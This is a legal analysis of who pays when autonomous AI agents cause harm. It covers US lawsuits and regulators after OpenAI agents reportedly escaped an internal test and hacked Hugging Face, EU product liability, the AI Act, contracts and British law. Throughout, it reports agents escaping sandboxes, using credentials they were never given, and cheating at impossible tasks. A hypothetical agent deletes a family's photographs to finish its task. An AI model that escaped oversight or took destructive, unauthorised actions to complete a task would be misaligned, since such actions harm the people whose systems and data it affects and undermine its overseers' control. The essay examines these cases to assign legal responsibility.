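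LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking. Even if the statute bars that defence, LASST must still prove under the hacking law that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI could also argue that the statute concerns harm to the plaintiff, and that LASST's loss was its staff's time, which the agents did not directly cause.

### Regulators and attorneys general

A state can sue even if it was not hacked. California's complaint of 16 November relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the law against unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and, Boone reports, to make the company give up any profits from practices the state considers risky. Public nuisance claims have had unpredictable results in cases about whole industries. A California appeals court applied the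 law to makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

The state also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models in secure sandboxes under robust monitoring, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had got out. This claim avoids most of the difficulties with causation because the alleged wrong is the statements themselves. Such claims encourage companies to describe their safeguards accurately, but also to say less about them.

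Other states have begun by seeking information. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and 15 states have jointly demanded information about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* incorrectly states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The agents escaped from an internal test, so rules that apply when a company releases a product would not have covered them.

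Several larger state cases mostly concern other issues. The Florida Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, before the break-in. But on 28 September the state used that case to request a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight. Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of these states' claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

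The broadest private suit is against five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, including Public Citizen, list agent incidents involving a university's digital library, an Australian government health database and vote-count data in Georgia, as well as the false tip in Philadelphia. The plaintiffs will have to explain why each company's own conduct, rather than the industry's general behaviour, justifies an injunction against it.

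The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had issued subpoenas about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can act against deceptive statements and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A break-in at another company is not an obvious consumer injury, so a case over misleading safety claims may be easier to make. For a first violation of the general ban on deceptive and unfair practices, the FTC can usually get an order but not a fine.

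Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a proposed AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would hold the companies behind agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. Depending on its final wording, the bill could spare victims the dispute over knowledge that LASST now faces.

Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies write such warnings partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they were not warned. A plaintiff could also show a jury the warning as evidence that Anthropic foresaw this kind of harm.

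### Who holds the logs

All of these claims depend on records that the victim usually does not have. Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 actions that the intruder took on the company's servers, but nothing in them identified OpenAI.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* why this is normal. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has logs linked to accounts, but it sees only the text going in and out of the model and cannot tell which of its many sessions the victim is complaining about. The operator controls the harness and may have the fullest record, but also has the most reason to get rid of it.

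The researchers propose tracing an agent to the account running it by planting distinctive text where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, might put an odd reference number in a reply to the agent's message, then ask the model's host to search its logs for that number within a narrow period. A match identifies the session and the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests with operators who were not trying to hide. A malicious operator could filter out odd strings, so the researchers also tried unusual combinations of subject, layout and tone, which are harder to remove without spoiling the agent's work.

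Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, could have used something like this. He was exchanging messages with the agent in public, and a strange phrase in one of his replies would probably have reached the logs of whichever company hosted the model. But he would have needed an authorised body to make the request, and hosts that had agreed to answer it. The agent would also have to be still running, or at least still reading messages. The method does not work if the operator runs the model privately. A match also identifies only an account, which may be in a false name.

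It also assumes that the model's host is honest and has no stake in the result. In July, OpenAI was the host, the developer and the operator. In such a case, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to release or a court makes it hand over. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the state. Both may be true, since a detailed report can still leave out what an opponent wants to check.

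A plaintiff has a right to demand relevant records, so Hugging Face could probably have obtained many of the agents' traces by suing, though a judge might have kept them confidential. Evidence can be lost before then, because people have to preserve it only once they expect a lawsuit and can delete it earlier without doing anything wrong. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, so a court deciding what the company should have learned in June will have less evidence.

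Some engineers want to make agents identifiable from the start. The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project on 10 November, and Lopez compares it to the system of names and certificates that helps people verify who runs a website. Careful operators are the most likely to register. Lopez also worries about an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, leaving no owner to find, but acknowledges that nobody has documented one yet.

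Sometimes a victim can narrow the source only to a few companies, as with the model that wrote the attack on Shambaugh. California has a rule for a similar problem, from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had shot him, so the court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. Both hunters had been careless, so the rule would help someone in Shambaugh's position only if every provider had been careless too.

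## Responsibility set in advance: European product liability and contracts

Legislators and companies can settle in advance part of the question of who is responsible, whereas American victims mostly have to work out whom to sue after the damage has happened. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage even if they were careful. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a directive from 1985, although an update that substantially changes an old agent after that date would probably bring it under the new rules.

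### A family loses its photographs

In a hypothetical case, a hairdresser in Lyon pays for a household agent that a small French company built on an American company's model. She tells it to make room on the family computer for a new game and to keep going until the game runs. The task is impossible because the game needs 600 gigabytes and the disk holds 500. The harness gives the agent no way to end the task and sends it back to work after every failed installation. The agent deletes temporary files, then old programs, and finally fifteen years of family photographs.

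Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The French company is the manufacturer, so it is liable for defects in anything it built into the agent, including the model. The model is a component, so its American developer can be liable too, but only if the model itself is defective and made the agent defective. The developer also has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design, and could try to show that its model reliably gives up when a harness provides a way to exit. The French company cannot defend itself by arguing that the model was too persistent.

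The family therefore doesn't need to know which layer failed. It can sue the harness designer, which can then try to recover what it pays from the model developer. If both are liable, the family can collect the full amount from either, which protects it if the French company goes bankrupt. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can be liable as well.

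This arrangement is hard on small harness companies. The directive protects small software firms that supply a component to another manufacturer, by allowing that manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from them. But this rule does not help a small firm that buys from a very large supplier, as agent start-ups usually do.

Someone who changes the agent can also count as its manufacturer. Suppose a computer shop removes the agent's approval requests and sells the result as a "hands-free" edition. If the original maker had not foreseen such a change in its risk assessment, and the change increases the danger, the shop is liable as though it had made the product, unless it proves that the damage came from a part it didn't change. The hairdresser would not become a manufacturer by switching off approvals at home, because she isn't supplying the agent to anyone or using it commercially.

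### Defect and proof

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by whether the company was careless. They consider foreseeable use, including users' lapses of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The public would surely expect a household agent not to erase a family's photographs to make room for a game, even if the manual warned that it might delete files.

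According to the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the law, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This goes further than California's AB 316, under which a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A European manufacturer can avoid liability only by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, and individual countries can remove that defence for some products. Since 2025, researchers have been publishing experiments on agents that cheat at impossible tasks, so the defence would be weak here.

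However, the directive also includes a rule that favours manufacturers, which is that the arrival of a better product does not by itself prove that the older one was defective. The family could therefore not win just by showing that a newer model deletes less.

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it gets help. Once it has made a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose evidence. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

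- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The family would argue that deleting the photographs was just as obvious a malfunction. The French company would reply that the hairdresser had asked for files to be deleted, and that the agent merely chose the wrong ones.

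If the court accepted that reply, the family could still rely on a rule for complex cases. When proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court will then presume it. According to the recitals, a claimant should not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The rule helps the family because they have only one wiped disk as evidence, while the company can replay the run a thousand times to see how often the agent deletes photographs. The company can use its replays to rebut the presumption, but it then has to produce them.

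The court can reduce the award if the hairdresser was careless, perhaps because she had switched off approvals. An outsider's contribution to the harm, such as a game publisher misstating how much space the game needed, is not a ground for reducing it.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The family could win their claim and still receive very little. Compensation covers the cost of recovering the data, and if a free backup restores it, the family may have no financial loss. Photographs that are lost permanently have no market price, and national law determines whether the family can be compensated for the distress.

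Many of the losses in the earlier cases fall outside the law altogether:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The family's photographs | Yes | Private data |
| The family computer, if the agent ruined it | Yes | Property with some private use |
| A calendar of family events and hairdressing appointments | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| PocketOS's bookings database | No | Only human beings can claim, and the owner is a company |
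| Hugging Face's costs after the break-in | No | Same reason |
| Private information that Anthropic's January agent read | No | Reading data does not destroy or corrupt it |
| Shambaugh's reputation | No | Only medically recognised psychological harm would count |

The rules treat mixed use oddly. A computer that a hairdresser uses for both work and home is covered, but a calendar on it that serves both purposes is not. According to the recitals, this is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. It excludes much of the damage that agents are likely to do, because people so often use them on work files.

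The directive's main advantage over a contract, however, is that a victim does not have to be the customer to claim. If the household agent had got into a neighbour's computer and wiped her photographs, she could claim too.

A test before release may also fall outside European product liability law, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence probably covers the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. A manufacturer that makes a product for its own use can still be liable, since the first commercial use of a product in the EU can count as putting it into service, but a laboratory test in the United States would hardly count. A private person whose files had been on the attacked servers would have a slightly better argument about the few agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on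 the market, though only with its filters on.

Free software is also exempt if its authors supply it outside a business. Someone who connects a free harness like OpenClaw to a commercial model may therefore be able to sue only the model's developer, and would have to show that the model itself was defective.

All these victims can still bring ordinary claims under national law, including negligence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in such claims. Companies in Europe hacked by agents therefore face much the same problems of evidence as those in the United States.

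### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety duties and fines but gives victims no compensation. It divides most duties between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

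A harness designer that sells an agent under its own name is a provider from the start, even if it did not train the model. In the Lyon case, the French company is the provider of the agent, the American company is the provider of the model, and the hairdresser has neither role. The ticket company in the earlier example was a deployer, but it would also have been a provider if it had built its own harness around a model for use in its business.

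A company can also become a provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as turning the household agent into one that sorts job applications. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. A harness designer needs this information and access from a model developer. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in its terms may be enough.

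Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their models and tools, setting out what information and help the suppliers will give them. Other high-risk duties would suit looping agents well. Providers must build systems that people can oversee and stop, and deployers must assign competent overseers and keep logs for at least six months. However, "high-risk" mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and safety parts in regulated products. Most coding and household agents fall outside these categories, and the July amendment postponed these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, sets out the new dates.

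| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid banned practices | Providers and deployers | February 2025; two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | February 2025; weaker since July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models; manage the risks of the most powerful | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; until 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
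| High-risk duties for listed uses | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's most important duties for agents at present fall on developers of the most powerful models, who must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July, the EU's AI Office gained stronger powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The model's developer therefore has more to do under the Act today than the company that puts the model in a loop, although that company is first in line to pay compensation under the product liability directive.

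Singapore, by contrast, starts with the organisation that uses the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists model developers, platform and tool providers, application developers, deployers and end users, and states that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. Under the framework, deployers should use contracts to clarify what their suppliers must do, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

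IMDA recommends setting limits in software rather than through instructions in a prompt, and refusing an action by default when the human supervisor cannot be reached. It describes an agent from the company Cyber Sierra that answers questionnaires. The agent's harness ends the run if the agent fails its quality checks three times. The same rule would have stopped the household agent after its third failed installation, quite possibly before it reached the photographs. A deployer often can't inspect the model, so the advice to rely on hard limits is more useful than the general statement that the deployer is accountable. The framework has no rules on who compensates an injured outsider.

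### What the contracts say

Model developers' contracts generally shift responsibility towards the customer. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for consumers outside Europe capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. For someone paying $20 a month, that is at most $240. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had a similar cap and made users responsible for the actions Claude took for them.

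Business customers got more protection, mainly against claims that the service infringed somebody's intellectual property. Both companies promised to defend them against such claims, a promise called an *indemnity*, but this did not cover claims that an agent had broken into a computer or deleted data. Customers gave indemnities in return, for example for claims about use that broke the rules and, in OpenAI's case, about the applications customers had built. Each company generally limited its liability to a year's fees.

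The 2023 disclaimer for Auto-GPT, a free AI agent, went further by making users accept all risks, including data loss, and promise to indemnify the developers against any claim arising from their use of the program. Such terms are more understandable from volunteers than from a company that sells an agent for unattended work.

There is a reasonable case for leaving some of the risk with the customer, because a model developer can control its training data and can't see what access a customer gives an agent. But the developer also controls how readily the model uses a password it happens to find, and the customer can do little about that. A contract that leaves all the risk with the customer gives the developer less reason to fix a problem that only the developer can fix.

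These terms do not bind anyone who never agreed to them. Suppose again that the ticket company's partner wins $180,000 after the reduction for the partner's own fault, and that the jury assigned $80,000 of this to the model developer. The developer cannot use a cap in the ticket company's contract to limit the partner's claim. But if the ticket company pays the full award and then seeks the developer's $80,000 share, the cap might well apply. If the ticket company's fees were $12,000 a year, it could recover as little as $12,000 and bear the other $68,000 itself.

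Unlike the partner, PocketOS was a customer of the companies it blamed, so its contracts with them could limit what it recovers. In Europe, a contract term that limits liability under the directive has no effect against the injured person, so the hairdresser could ignore a $240 cap.

### The British view

A July 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, also puts contracts first. The statement is influential but does not bind courts, and it covers only unintended harm. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it concludes that English law can already handle such harm. Contracts will usually divide responsibility among those in the supply chain, and negligence law will usually govern claims by people outside it.

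The taskforce thinks that if an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, it is "highly likely" that its developer, its deployer or both would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

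The taskforce is more lenient towards developers of general-purpose models, because these models have so many uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that application developers and deployers may therefore be left with liability unless their contracts shift it to someone else. For an agent, the application developer or deployer is often the harness designer.

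The reasoning on general-purpose models is weaker since the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the week after the statement appeared, and Anthropic found cases of its own later that month. A model developer can now foresee that a blocked agent may try to use things nobody meant it to use, even if the developer may not foresee that a hairdresser will use its model to install a game.

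English and EU law also treat updates differently. A&O Shearman explains that under English law, a developer that has sent out updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. That could discourage a cautious company from sending any. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer keeps control of its product as long as it can update it, so it gains nothing by leaving a known danger alone.

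If the hairdresser lived in Leeds, she would find it harder to claim against the model developer. The taskforce expects strict product liability to apply mainly when AI is part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing this. She would have a stronger claim against the company that sold her the agent, because British consumer law gives a remedy when paid-for digital content damages a customer's other files and reasonable care would have prevented the damage.

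### Does final responsibility rest with the user?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues from theory for an approach close to that of the contracts. He uses Promise Theory, which treats people, programs and tools as independent actors that can each promise only their own behaviour. Whoever receives an offer can refuse it, just as nobody can make another person catch a ball. Burgess concludes that the receiver, who is farthest "downstream", always has the power to choose.

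In an AI agent, the model produces text, the surrounding software determines whether to act on it, and a tool then accepts or refuses the request. The end user has the "final responsibility" for choosing to use this whole chain. In Burgess's view, a user who accepts the terms and conditions also takes on responsibility for safe use, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

This argument is partly right. The hairdresser chose to run the agent, and nobody else decided what its task would be. The argument also means that a harness designer can't blame everything on the model, since the harness could have blocked the deletion. But that weakens the case against the hairdresser. She made one choice, before the run began. The harness accepted every request after that, including the one that erased the photographs, so the harness, rather than the hairdresser, was in a position to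 stop the deletion when it was requested.

Taken literally, the principle also makes parties other than the user responsible. Burgess holds that tools are responsible for allowing the access an agent requests. By that reasoning, Hugging Face would be responsible for letting OpenAI's agents in, since its servers could have refused their requests. But most people would blame a burglar even if a better lock would have kept him out. Blame also depends on knowledge, and the end user usually knows the least about how a model behaves when it is stuck.

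The appeal to terms and conditions fails for third parties, who never accepted any, and for European consumers with a claim under the directive. Burgess also concedes that the AI agent has ultimate responsibility for protecting the user and resolving any problems involving third parties, that the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and that negligence could change how blame is divided. Since he holds several parties ultimately responsible for different things, his argument doesn't justify leaving the user with the whole loss.

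British law on self-driving cars takes nearly the opposite approach. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the manufacturer or software developer answer for how a car drives itself, and the person in charge of the car is not criminally liable for it. That person is at the very end of the supply chain but has handed over control of the driving. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight has done much the same. But a passenger usually chooses only the destination, whereas an agent's user can also set rules for how it pursues the goal and decide what it can access. It is fair to hold users responsible for those choices, provided that the product gave them a real chance to make them well.
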